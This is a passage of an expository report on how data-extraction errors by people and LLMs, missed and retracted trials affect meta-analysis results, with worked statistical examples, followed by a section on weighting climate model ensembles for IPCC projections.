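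Some of the reported gap between error rates is due to careless reading. Mathes and colleagues describe an experiment by Buscemi and colleagues in which one extractor plus a verifier made more errors than two independent extractors. Their text gives the gap as a "risk difference" of 21.7 percent, which would mean 21.7 percentage points, but their table labels it a relative difference. The table is presumably right, because Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, quote human error rates of 17.7 percent for one extractor and 14.5 percent for two, a gap of about 3 points, or 22 percent in relative terms. If so, a second independent extractor helps much less than the text suggests.

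### Tools working alone

Evaluators usually run a tool on papers from which people have already extracted data and count how often its answers match theirs. Like the studies above, Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Hallucination vs interpretation*, where they rebuilt the table of a published review on AI in medical education. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* also used it to test an open-source system on three datasets.

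| Evaluation | Material | Scored against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achterberg and colleagues | 10 digital health papers, 15 questions each | Two researchers' answers | Precision 82–85% and recall 81–82% for two larger models; 62% and 56% for a small one |
| Cinar and colleagues | 536 papers that model the spread of COVID-19, 21 fields each | Human consensus | 78% accuracy for GPT-4.1, 82% for GPT-5 |
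| Jensen and colleagues | 11 trials of exercise to prevent falls, 22 questions each, asked twice | Human consensus | 92% correct, 5% false |
| Long and colleagues | 187 papers, 17 questions each | The paper, wherever AI and human answers differed | 1.5% inaccurate (people: 4.4%) |
| *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* | Three datasets | Manual extraction | 73%, 75% and 96% accuracy |

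These percentages are hard to compare because each team scored answers differently. Achterberg and colleagues counted an LLM's answer as right if either researcher had given it, and counted an answer as missed only if both researchers had given it. This scoring favors the LLM, and the test covered only 150 data points. Jensen and colleagues accepted answers with false additional details as long as they answered the question correctly. They also compared ChatGPT's 5 percent rate of false answers with the human error rates of 14.5 and 17.7 percent. Including incomplete and missing answers raises ChatGPT's error rate to 7.6 percent, but the human figures come from different papers and a different scoring rule.

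The result from Long and colleagues is the most favourable to AI. The LLM's answers differed from the original reviewers' in 769 of 3,179 cases. Most of these disagreements were matters of interpretation, such as a different level of detail or a neighbouring category. The human answer was inaccurate almost three times as often as the LLM's. However, an error that both made would not show up as a disagreement, so both error rates are minimums. Another LLM did the first comparison of the answers with the papers, and the team had refined its prompts on the same table until agreement stopped improving. The LLM's almost threefold advantage therefore needs to be tested on new papers.

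Extraction accuracy varies widely with the type of question. In Cinar and colleagues' study, both AI models scored 98 percent on whether a paper used a standard protocol to document its model, but only 54 and 71 percent on which kinds of model evaluation its authors had performed, and 32 and 37 percent on the authors' detailed disciplines. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, ChatGPT found all the relevant data in 29 of 30 cases for study design, but in only 21 of 30 for items specific to the review.

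These tests mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably misread fewer tables. They also measured the tools working alone, whereas in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) a person verified the LLM's work.

### Missing, wrong and invented values

When LLMs extract data from studies, they mostly err by leaving things out, as people do. In April 2025, researchers tested three models on 58 randomised trials of treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and bone conditions. Missing fields made up 88 percent of the errors and wrong values 10 percent. Depending on the model and the prompt, the models extracted between 21 and 76 percent of the statistical results. Prompts that named the outcomes of interest raised recall by about 15 points on average, while asking a model to review its own answers raised it by less than 2.

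A wrong value is harder for a reviewer to notice than an omission, because it usually looks plausible, while an omission leaves an empty cell. Xu and colleagues found a meta-analysis that listed 482 patients with heart failure in one arm of a trial. The correct number was 68, and 482 was the number who had stopped treatment because of side effects. Such an error can change a pooled result, and a reviewer who only checks that 482 appears in the trial's paper will not catch it.

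Invented values are most likely when a paper doesn't contain the answer. In Jensen and colleagues' study, the papers lacked the answer to 48 of 242 questions, and ChatGPT gave false information more often on these. Its two runs received the same rating on 98 percent of the questions the papers answered, but on only 77 percent of those they didn't. Asking first whether the study had collected the data did not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues describe human reviewers making a similar error, entering zero severe infections for a trial that had not reported severe infections.

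### Automated judgements of risk of bias

To judge risk of bias, a reviewer has to find out what the researchers did and then decide whether it matters. For instance, a lack of blinding could distort a score for swelling but is unlikely to distort a count of deaths. To tell whether researchers left out unwelcome results, a reviewer also has to compare the paper with the trial's protocol or registration.

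RobotReviewer, an early machine-learning system, reads a trial report, proposes a rating for each type of bias and highlights the sentences that support it. Its developers, Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace, trained it on 12,808 trial reports by matching them with the ratings and quotations in Cochrane reviews. In their 2016 evaluation, its ratings were 71 percent accurate, compared with 78 percent for ratings from a second Cochrane review of the same trial. It was better at finding evidence, and experienced reviewers found its supporting sentences about as relevant as those people had chosen. *RoBuster* provides material for training systems to find such evidence, in the form of a collection of physiotherapy and rehabilitation trials with the relevant passages marked.

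Results for LLMs vary a lot. In early comparisons, they misjudged 10 to 15 percent of items in randomised trials and 40 to 56 percent in observational studies. Observational studies matter more in environmental health, where researchers often cannot run trials. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues (2025) had Claude 2 rate 100 trials with RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials. Its overall rating matched the Cochrane authors' rating only 41 percent of the time. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) concludes that LLMs are "not reliable autonomous agents" for the related task of checking whether trial reports contain the details that the CONSORT guideline requires.

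### What agreement with experts can show

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, especially if they give most studies the same rating. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each rate 90 of 100 trials as low risk and 10 as high risk, and they agree on 90 trials. By chance, both would rate 81 percent of trials as low risk (0.9 × 0.9) and 1 percent as high risk (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 82 percent, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each had instead rated half the trials as low risk, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 90 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

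Kappa can therefore be low even when raters agree on nearly everything, which is why Jensen and colleagues used a different statistic. Kappa is undefined when all raters give the same answer for every item, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in Cinar and colleagues' data, where the reviewers and both LLMs answered "yes" for all 536 papers when asked whether the authors stated their model's purpose. Both LLMs scored 100 percent, but a program that always printed "yes" would have done the same.

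Kappa also cannot correct for experts' mistakes. Two experts who are each right on 85 percent of trials, and who make their errors independently, will agree on 74.5 percent of trials (0.85² + 0.15²). If half the trials are truly low risk, their kappa is 0.49. A perfect tool would agree with either expert on only 85 percent of the same trials, for a kappa of 0.70. A tool could score higher only by repeating some of the expert's errors.

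Teams can reduce this problem by having a third person settle disagreements. In Cinar and colleagues' study, GPT-5 matched the final, settled answers 82 percent of the time. The comparable human figure is how often the original reviewers matched those answers, not how often they agreed with each other (74 percent), which would make GPT-5 look better than the reviewers. If the third reviewer always chose one of the two original answers, the original reviewers matched the final ones about 87 percent of the time on average (74 percent plus half of the remaining 26).

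Agreement between people rating risk of bias can be very low. When Minozzi and colleagues (2020) had four people apply RoB 2 to the same trials, their kappa, in a version for several raters, was 0.16. Claude 2's kappa with the Cochrane authors was 0.22 for the overall rating. The two studies used different trials, so this doesn't show that Claude 2 was as good as a person. But a low score against one team's ratings is weak evidence of whether the tool or the team was wrong.

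Other results point more clearly to a shortfall in the tools. In Achterberg and colleagues' study, the two researchers agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.93) but less with the two larger LLMs (0.75 to 0.78). The researchers had discussed how to interpret the questions, and the prompts did not fully capture those discussions. An LLM that lacks a team's unwritten conventions will keep departing from them, however well it reads the papers. By contrast, Long and colleagues found that people agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the LLM, and that both kinds of agreement were lower on the same interpretive questions. Clearer written instructions would probably help both people and LLMs.

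The two larger LLMs in Achterberg and colleagues' test agreed more with each other (0.85) than with either researcher. Cinar and colleagues suggest that agreement between models can reveal mistakes in the human answers, though they concede that models may also agree because their training data overlap or because they worked from the same faulty PDF conversion. A model that is too lenient about one type of bias introduces the same error into every review that uses it, whereas inconsistent experts are lenient in some reviews and strict in others.

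## How errors change a pooled result

A mistake in a review's data can reverse the conclusion or barely change it, depending mostly on how much weight the affected study has in the meta-analysis and how far the mistake moves that study's result.

### Inverse-variance pooling

A very common way to combine studies is the inverse-variance method, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook. Each study's result y gets a weight w that depends on its standard error (SE):

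pooled estimate = Σ(w × y) ÷ Σw, where w = 1 ÷ SE²

The pooled estimate has a standard error of 1 ÷ √Σw, and its 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

Suppose five trials of a treatment have log risk ratios of −0.30, −0.20, −0.25, −0.15 and −0.30. A log risk ratio is the natural logarithm of the risk ratio, so 0 means no effect and a negative number means fewer events among treated people. Each trial has a standard error of 0.20 and therefore a weight of 25. The pooled value is −0.24, with an interval from −0.42 to −0.06. This corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.79 (0.66 to 0.94), a clear benefit.

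This is a fixed-effect calculation, which assumes that all the trials estimate the same effect. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial. It estimates the variance of those true effects, τ², and adds it to each trial's own variance:

w = 1 ÷ (SE² + τ²)

Adding the same τ² to every trial's variance makes the weights more equal. A trial with a standard error of 0.10 has four times the weight of one with 0.20 in a fixed-effect model, but only 1.6 times the weight in a random-effects model if τ² is 0.04. In the example, the five results differ less than they usually would by chance alone, so the estimate of τ² is zero and both models give the same answer.

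### A reversed sign and a misread standard error

Suppose the person or program extracting data from the last trial swaps its two groups. That trial's log risk ratio changes from −0.30 to +0.30, and the pooled value becomes −0.12 (−0.30 to 0.06). The interval now includes zero, meaning no effect, so reviewers would call the evidence inconclusive. A random-effects model gives the same estimate with a wider interval, from −0.33 to 0.09.

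People seldom assign numbers to the wrong group. Xu and colleagues found 1,762 trial entries in published reviews of side effects that they could not reproduce, and only 33 of those had this error. It is unclear whether LLMs make this mistake more often.

Entering a standard error as a standard deviation changes a trial's weight but not its result. Standard deviations come with outcomes measured on a scale, so in this example the five numbers stand for differences in an average swelling score. The last trial has 100 people in each group and reports a standard error for each group's average, which the extractor enters as a standard deviation. The software divides it by √100 to get a standard error, which is then 10 times too small. The trial's weight rises 100-fold, from 25 to 2,500, which is 96 percent of the total.

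The pooled value becomes −0.30 (−0.34 to −0.26). The benefit looks larger and far more certain than it is, and the interval excludes the correct estimate of −0.24. If the extractor had also swapped the groups in that trial, the review would have reported a precise harm of +0.28 (0.24 to 0.32).

A random-effects model limits this damage only when the trials' results already vary. No trial's weight can exceed 1 ÷ τ², so with a τ² of 0.04 the misread trial would have about twice the weight of each of the others. In the example, τ² is still zero after the mistake, so the model does not limit the damage.

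### Random and shared error

Averaging more studies reduces error only to the extent that the studies err independently. Suppose each of k equally precise studies has a random error with standard deviation σ, and all of them share a bias b. The expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ² ÷ k

The second term shrinks as studies accumulate, and the first never does. With a σ of 0.20, as in the example, and a shared bias of 0.10:

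| Studies | Expected squared error | Share due to the bias | Chance that the 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0180 | 56% | 80% |
| 20 | 0.0120 | 83% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.0104 | 96% | 0.1% |

When the results in a review share a bias, adding more of them narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, so a large review is more misleading than a small one. The bias could come from the trials themselves, for instance if none of them blinded the people who measured swelling, or from an extraction tool that always picks the most favourable of several reported time points. A random-effects model doesn't solve the problem. Deeks and colleagues point out that its average is right only if the studies' biases are symmetrical, with some results too high and others too low, and they consider this unlikely.

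### Miscopied data in published reviews

Xu and colleagues corrected extraction errors in 288 meta-analyses of side effects and reran them. The direction of the effect changed in 10 (3.5 percent), and statistical significance changed in 19 (6.6 percent). The estimate moved by at least 20 percent in 37 and by at least 50 percent in 13. In the most dramatic example, the odds ratio fell from 3.82 (1.27 to 11.45), which suggested serious harm, to 0.93 (0.63 to 1.37).

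All 288 meta-analyses contained at least one error, as did 67 percent of the 829 in the full sample. Xu and colleagues left out meta-analyses with entries too ambiguous to correct. If correcting the excluded ones would have changed their statistical significance equally often, extraction errors made the significance wrong in about 4 percent of the full sample.

Results for side effects are especially sensitive to errors, because serious side effects are rare and a single miscounted event matters. If two of 50 treated people and one of 50 untreated people die, the risk ratio is 2. An extractor who records one death in each group changes it to 1. Xu and colleagues note that errors had smaller effects on results in earlier studies, which mostly looked at outcomes measured on a scale.

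Correcting the errors in these reviews made the estimate smaller in 151 meta-analyses and larger in 137, roughly what one would expect if extractors made mostly random mistakes. Some types of error are more one-sided, though. One in eight errors came from assuming that a trial had no events because its report mentioned none, which usually pulls the estimate towards no effect. An LLM that habitually fills gaps with zeros would make this error in every trial whose report left the outcome out.

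There is less evidence about how errors by AI tools affect pooled results. In *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight LLMs extract data from 90 papers on intercropping (growing two crops together). A single direct prompt worked better than a staged workflow or a team of agents, but it averaged only 0.577 on a scale where 1 means complete and correct data.

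They then used the extracted data to repeat a published analysis of whether intercropping saves more land when the two crops' growing periods overlap less. Most combinations of model and method recovered the direction of the relationship but not its size. That might be good enough for someone who only wants to know whether staggered planting helps, but not for a regulator who has to turn the size of an effect into an exposure limit.

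### Missed studies

Leaving out a study moves the pooled estimate by

s ÷ (1 − s) × (pooled estimate − y)

where s is the missed study's share of the total weight and y is its result. If the missed study agrees with the pooled estimate, the second factor is zero and the review loses only precision. Without the last of the five trials, for instance, the pooled value is −0.225 (−0.42 to −0.03), still a clear benefit. But suppose the search missed a sixth trial of the same size with a result of +0.30. With that trial included, the pooled value would have been −0.15 (−0.31 to 0.01), so the miss has turned inconclusive evidence into an apparent benefit.

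Losing precision can also change a conclusion. If a tool found only two of the five trials and they happened to average −0.24, the interval would run from −0.52 to 0.04 and so include zero.

Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, randomly removed publications from 32 Cochrane reviews covering 824 outcomes. Removing one publication per review reduced average recall to 92 percent and changed 4.6 percent of the outcomes. Removing five reduced recall to 63 percent and changed 24 percent. They counted almost any numerical difference as a change, so the share of altered conclusions would be lower. But about half of the outcomes relied on only one or two studies, and a missed publication often removed all the evidence for an outcome. With five publications removed per review, 80 outcomes had no usable data left, while only about eight switched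 direction.

Real searches don't miss studies at random. *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020) repeated the searches of 47 Cochrane reviews in 14 shortened versions, such as using only one database. Depending on the version, the pooled estimate switched direction in 4 to 9 percent of the meta-analyses, and another 2 to 4 percent had too little data left to calculate one. None of the reversed estimates was statistically significant. On average, the shortened searches made the results slightly less precise but did not shift them towards or away from the treatment.

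That average includes one severe case, a meta-analysis of people who dropped out because of side effects. Two of its five trials were unpublished data from the manufacturer, and none of the shortened searches found them. Together they had 82.5 percent of the weight, which makes the multiplier in the formula 4.7, compared with 0.25 for missing one of five equally weighted trials. The odds ratio changed by a factor of up to 2.4. In a recall figure, the two trials would have counted the same as any others.

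Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019) simulated cruder shortcuts on 2,512 Cochrane reviews in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*. Statistical significance changed in 6.5 percent of meta-analyses when they kept only trials indexed in PubMed, a large medical database, and in up to 38.6 percent with other shortcuts, such as dropping small or old trials. For comparison, they cite a survey of 556 guideline developers and policymakers, who would accept a median 10 percent risk of a wrong answer in exchange for a faster review.

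Changes in reviewers' conclusions seem to be more common than reversals. In *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches* (2018), which used 60 Cochrane reviews, the reviews' original authors judged whether the reduced evidence would have changed their conclusions. According to Marshall and colleagues, it would have in 8 to 27 percent of cases, depending on the search, including cases where they would only have been less certain.

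Direct tests of screening tools are small but fairly reassuring. *Performance of a Large Language Model in Screening Citations* (2024) found that the pooled results for one clinical question were comparable with and without the studies an LLM had missed. In *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* (2023), one person screened using ranking software. In two projects, this missed studies that other sources would not have turned up, but adding them would not have changed either conclusion.

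A wrongly added study can shift a pooled estimate just as a missed one can. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an agent system that included five of the seven studies in a published meta-analysis and added three others. The system missed one of the remaining two in its search and could not readily get the full text of the other. One of the three additions measured people's preferences for LLM-written messages rather than persuasion, and the original meta-analysis's lead author judged it not directly relevant.

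### Retracted and fabricated trials

A reviewer or a program can find a trial, copy every number correctly and still bring false data into the review, because someone made the trial up. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from trials that journals later retracted. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, a study known as VITALITY, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials. About a quarter of these had entered meta-analyses, in 847 systematic reviews. The team recalculated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without the retracted trials:

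| Change after removal | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

These shares apply only to meta-analyses that included a retracted trial. They also probably overstate the effect of the false data, since removing any trial reduces precision. In the example, removing two of the five trials makes the result inconclusive for three of the ten possible pairs, even if all five trials are genuine. VITALITY did not remove sound trials for comparison. It also counted the loss of all evidence as a change, and in 5 percent of the affected meta-analyses every trial had been retracted. Those meta-analyses could account for as much as half of the changes in direction.

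Smaller studies differ on how often errors change a pooled result. Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for doctors, summarises an analysis in which significance changed in 18 of 173 meta-analyses, or about 10 percent. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one sample of 229 meta-analyses in which removing retracted papers made no significant difference, and another of 22 in which it altered more than half. It also describes a meta-analysis of ivermectin for COVID-19 that no longer showed fewer deaths after researchers excluded two publications.

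Part of the disagreement may be due to clustering. One VITALITY example compares two drugs against nausea after surgery. With all 19 trials, the risk ratio was 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77), but 16 were later retracted, and the other three gave 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33). Fabricated trials can have a common source, such as a prolific fraudster or a paper mill (a business that produces fake manuscripts for sale). *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (2026) links the VITALITY trials to authors with many retractions, including 30 with between 33 and 221 each. At least 172 of the trials came from paper mills. When one source supplies most of the trials on a question, its fabrications act as a shared bias.

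Checking a list of included trials against a database of retractions is a simple lookup that doesn't require AI. CRESS, a French research centre, points reviewers to the Feet of Clay Detector, a tool that flags papers that cite retracted work. There is little direct evidence on whether the LLMs that screen and extract studies detect retractions. A PDF saved before a retraction won't contain the retraction notice, so a team should not rely on the LLM to detect it.

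Of the 847 reviews in the VITALITY study, 38 percent came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so even a perfect check for retractions at publication would have warned only those teams. The other reviews would have needed a check after publication, and then a correction. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) argues for automating both detection and correction, and cites a finding that review teams corrected only 5 percent of affected reviews.

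Spotting a fabricated trial before its retraction is much harder. VITALITY cites an estimate that journals take a median of 22 months to publish a first correction after someone raises a concern. In the meantime, reviewers can use checklists to judge whether a trial is trustworthy. Missing registration is a weak warning sign because many genuine older trials were never registered.

### What the statistical checks can detect

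Reviewers routinely test whether their studies disagree more than chance would explain. The usual statistic is I², the percentage of the variation between results that comes from real differences or errors rather than chance:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q, where Q = Σ w × (y − pooled estimate)²

Negative values of I² count as zero. As a rough guide, Deeks and colleagues suggest that an I² below 40 percent "might not be important", but they warn that the figure is very uncertain when there are few studies. Meta-analyses usually have few studies, and the median in Marshall and colleagues' sample was four.

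A second check is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different choices or data. In the leave-one-out version, reviewers drop one study at a time to see whether the result depends on any single study. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that includes this as a standard step. The table shows the results of both checks for the five-trial example.

| Error | Reported result | Correct result | I² as reported | Leave-one-out |
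|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups swapped in the last trial | −0.12 (−0.30 to 0.06) | −0.24 (−0.42 to −0.06) | 31% | Clear benefit without that trial |
| Last trial's standard error 10 times too small | −0.30 (−0.34 to −0.26) | −0.24 (−0.42 to −0.06) | 0% | Interval five times as wide without that trial |
| Every trial overstates the benefit by 0.10 | −0.24 (−0.42 to −0.06) | −0.14 (−0.32 to 0.04) | 0% | Nothing unusual |
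| Sixth trial, with a result of +0.30, missed | −0.24 (−0.42 to −0.06) | −0.15 (−0.31 to 0.01) | 0% | Nothing unusual |
| First and last trials fabricated | −0.24 (−0.42 to −0.06) | −0.20 (−0.43 to 0.03) | 0% | Nothing unusual |

Checking I² would probably not have revealed any of these errors. Deeks and colleagues say that entering standard errors as standard deviations can make studies appear to disagree severely. In the example, this happens if the extractor makes the mistake in all five trials, which raises I² to 91 percent. If the extractor misreads only one trial, the other four have intervals wide enough to still overlap with that trial's interval.

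Leave-one-out analysis points to the two errors that affect a single trial, but someone still has to check the paper to distinguish a mistake from a genuine outlier. The analysis fails on the fabricated pair because each fake trial remains in the data when the other is dropped. A shared bias shifts all the results equally, so comparing the included trials can't reveal it.

Reviewers can check for missing studies with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision and may show a gap where small, unfavourable studies should be. The method needs more data than most reviews have, and *meta-pipe* warns users when a meta-analysis has fewer than ten studies. Otherwise, reviewers have to look outside their own dataset, for example in trial registries for unpublished results, in the original papers for miscopied numbers and in retraction databases for withdrawn trials.

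## Weighting climate models

Climate scientists also combine many results into one estimate, but they can't weight them by inverse variance. A trial's standard error depends largely on how many people took part, whereas a climate model has no comparable measure of how far its projection for 2100 may be off. Scientists either weight every model equally or weight the models by something else, such as how well each one reproduces the past climate. In the IPCC's latest projections, using other evidence to constrain the models lowered the best estimates of warming by the end of the century by up to 0.4 degrees Celsius and the upper limits by up to 0.9 degrees.

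### Ensembles and equal votes

A climate model is a program that divides the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells and calculates how energy, air and water move between them. Modelling groups have to approximate clouds and other features smaller than a cell, and their methods differ. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), groups around the world run the same experiments so that scientists can compare the results and combine them into a multi-model ensemble. Its sixth phase, CMIP6, supplied most of the simulations for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report.

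The usual way to combine climate models is "model democracy", which weights every model equally and treats their average as the best estimate and their spread as the uncertainty. In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) list four assumptions behind this method: the models are reasonably independent, they are equally plausible, they are distributed around reality, and their range represents what scientists believe the uncertainty to be. They argue that, strictly speaking, none of these assumptions holds.

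Modelling groups borrow ideas and large parts of their code from each other. Some of the models that Knutti and colleagues examined simulate almost no Arctic sea ice in September today, while others simulate more in 2100 than satellites observe now. All models share some simplifications, which can bias the whole ensemble in one direction, and averaging doesn't remove this shared error, just as it doesn't in a meta-analysis. The ensemble's range of projections could be too wide because it includes unrealistic models, or too narrow because every model leaves out the same process.

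For most quantities, the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report took the range that covered the middle 90 percent of the models but called it only "likely" (at least a 66 percent chance), as a rough allowance for errors that the spread between models doesn't reflect. Working Group I kept this as the default in the Sixth Assessment Report. It found there was still no "universal, robust method" for weighting an ensemble, so experts had to use their judgement.

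Shared code matters more for some questions than for others. The IPCC chapter describes a test on the older CMIP5 models in which researchers treated any two models with the same atmosphere or ocean component as one. Doing so changed the average and range of global warming by much less than 0.1 degrees, but it substantially changed how much the models seemed to agree about El Niño. Nobody had yet done the same analysis for CMIP6, so the chapter did not adjust for shared components.

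### Hot models and the IPCC's correction

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC put it at 3 degrees, with a very likely range of 2 to 5, based on past warming, ancient climates and studies of physical processes. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18 percent of the CMIP6 models have a sensitivity above 5 degrees, and 27 percent are more sensitive than any CMIP5 model. Studies found that these "hot models" reproduced historical temperatures poorly.

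The number of hot models depends on which groups took part and what code they shared, so it is not itself evidence that the climate is very sensitive. Having more of them still raises the average if all models are weighted equally. The IPCC attributes only about half of the extra warming in CMIP6 compared with CMIP5 to more sensitive models, and the other half to a stronger heating effect in nominally comparable scenarios.

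Working Group I corrected its projections of global temperature in three steps:

1. The authors took three studies that had used observed warming to constrain the CMIP6 projections. For each 20-year period, they averaged the three studies' low estimates (the 5th percentiles), their medians and their high estimates (the 95th percentiles).
2. They ran an emulator, a very simple climate model with only two layers, and set it to match the IPCC's ranges for climate sensitivity and for the transient climate response (the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled, if it rises by 1 percent a year).
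3. They averaged the results of the first two steps, giving each half the weight.

One of the three studies, by Tokarska and colleagues, gave less weight to models whose past warming did not match observations. Another, by Ribes and colleagues, used a form of regression to combine the simulations with temperature records since 1850. The third, *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* (Liang and colleagues, 2020), weighted simulations by how realistic and how independent their warming trends were between 1970 and 2014.

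The table shows warming in 2081–2100 relative to 1850–1900, in degrees, with 5–95 percent ranges.

| Emissions scenario | CMIP6 with equal votes | IPCC's assessed warming |
|---|---|---|
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 2.0 (1.3–2.8) | 1.8 (1.3–2.4) |
| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | 2.9 (2.1–4.0) | 2.7 (2.1–3.5) |
| High (SSP3-7.0) | 3.9 (2.8–5.5) | 3.6 (2.8–4.6) |
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 4.8 (3.6–6.5) | 4.4 (3.3–5.7) |

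The correction mostly lowered the upper limits. The new ranges were also labeled "very likely" (at least 90 percent) instead of "likely", which expressed more confidence in a narrower range. The warming rates in the hot models were described as very unlikely but not impossible.

The IPCC's method gives each of the three studies a sixth of the total weight and the emulator a half, which is itself a judgement. The IPCC had high confidence in the result because the different approaches agreed, but they are not fully independent. All three studies rely on observed warming, and the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity partly does too. If a natural fluctuation made the recent trend unusually low or high, it would bias all of them in the same direction. However, the sensitivity range also draws on evidence from ancient climates and physical processes, which is a good reason to trust it more than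 a fourth analysis of the same trend. Averaging the percentiles was also cautious, because pooling the estimates as independent measurements would have produced a much narrower range.

A summary in *Nature* of the comment *Climate simulations* (2022) says the IPCC weighted the climate models and urges other researchers to do the same. This is only partly accurate, because the IPCC did not publish a weight for each model that others could reuse. According to Carbon Brief, researchers received constrained projections only for global temperature and sea level. Anyone studying local rainfall or daily extremes had to use the raw models. In *Too Hot To Be True*, a presentation to impact modellers, Lange (2022) warned that impacts would appear earlier and be larger in simulations based on CMIP6 than in those based on CMIP5.

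Carbon Brief's article suggests discarding models whose transient climate response is outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 degrees. This closely reproduces the IPCC's global projections but removes 40 percent of the models, including some that may be good at simulating rainfall. Alternatively, the article suggests keeping every model and comparing them at the same level of warming, such as 2 degrees, regardless of when each one reaches it. A hot model then no longer exaggerates the impacts just by warming faster. Policymakers still need a separate estimate of when the world will reach that level.

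### A formula for performance and independence

Knutti and colleagues proposed a formula that gives less weight to models that match observations poorly and to models that largely duplicate others:

wᵢ ∝ exp(−(Dᵢ ÷ s_D)²) ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ ÷ s_S)²)), where the sum runs over every other model j

Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The analyst chooses s_D and s_S, which determine how small a distance must be to count as close. Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

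The numerator equals 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly and falls towards zero as the model's distance from them grows. The denominator is roughly the number of copies of the model in the ensemble, counting the model itself. It is 1 for a model with no near-duplicates and 2 for a model with one exact duplicate, so each of those two models gets half the weight it would get alone.

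Suppose models A and B are near-copies (S ÷ s_S = 0.2) that both project 5.0 degrees of warming, with D ÷ s_D = 1. Model C projects 3.0 degrees, matches the observations better (D ÷ s_D = 0.5) and is unlike the other two (S ÷ s_S = 2). Before scaling, the weights are:

- A and B: exp(−1²) ÷ (1 + exp(−0.2²) + exp(−2²)) = 0.368 ÷ 1.979 = 0.186 each
- C: exp(−0.5²) ÷ (1 + 2 × exp(−2²)) = 0.779 ÷ 1.037 = 0.751

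| Weighting | Share of A and B together | Share of C | Average warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 67% | 33% | 4.33 |
| Independence only | 51% | 49% | 4.02 |
| Performance only | 49% | 51% | 3.97 |
| Both | 33% | 67% | 3.66 |
| Both, with s_D doubled | 46% | 54% | 3.93 |
| Both, with s_D halved | 5% | 95% | 3.10 |

The analyst can halve s_D and lower projected warming by more than half a degree without any new observation or simulation. The formula does not determine the right value of s_D.

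Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, chose s_D with a model-as-truth test. They treated one model's simulated past as the observations, used it to weight the other models, and checked whether the weighted projection captured the future that model simulated. They repeated this for each model and picked the smallest s_D for which the middle 80 percent of the weighted projections contained the "true" future 80 percent of the time. A smaller value would have produced too narrow a range.

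The best value ranged from 0.35 to 0.58, depending on the scenario and period, and they used the average of 0.43. They report that this simplification had little effect, presumably because no single model among the 33 could dominate as C does in the example. Even so, the top model had about four times the influence it would have had under equal weighting, and the bottom three had less than a twentieth.

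The analyst also has to decide what D measures. The past warming trend is the best single predictor of a model's future warming. But it can differ as much between two runs of one model as between two models, so a model can match the observed trend by luck. Brunner and colleagues based half of D on the trend and half on patterns and variability in temperature and air pressure. This combination did well in their tests and reduced the risk of making projections worse.

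With these weights, projected average warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 in the very high scenario fell from 4.1 to 3.7 degrees, and the 66 percent range narrowed by 13 percent. The IPCC did not include Brunner and colleagues' own result among the three it averaged. But an adapted version of their method did enter the IPCC assessment through Liang and colleagues, who used the trend as the only measure.

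Independence is harder to judge, because S compares models' output rather than how developers built them. If two groups independently got the climate right, their models would produce similar results and the formula would wrongly penalise both. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it minor in their case, since near-copies were much closer to each other than to the observations. Brunner and colleagues tested the weighting by adding a duplicate of MIROC6, an unusual Japanese model. The original lost almost half its weight and the others were unaffected, as one would hope. When they duplicated a German model with many relatives, most of the other models that lost weight shared components with it, but one had no obvious connection.

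### Learned weights and constraints

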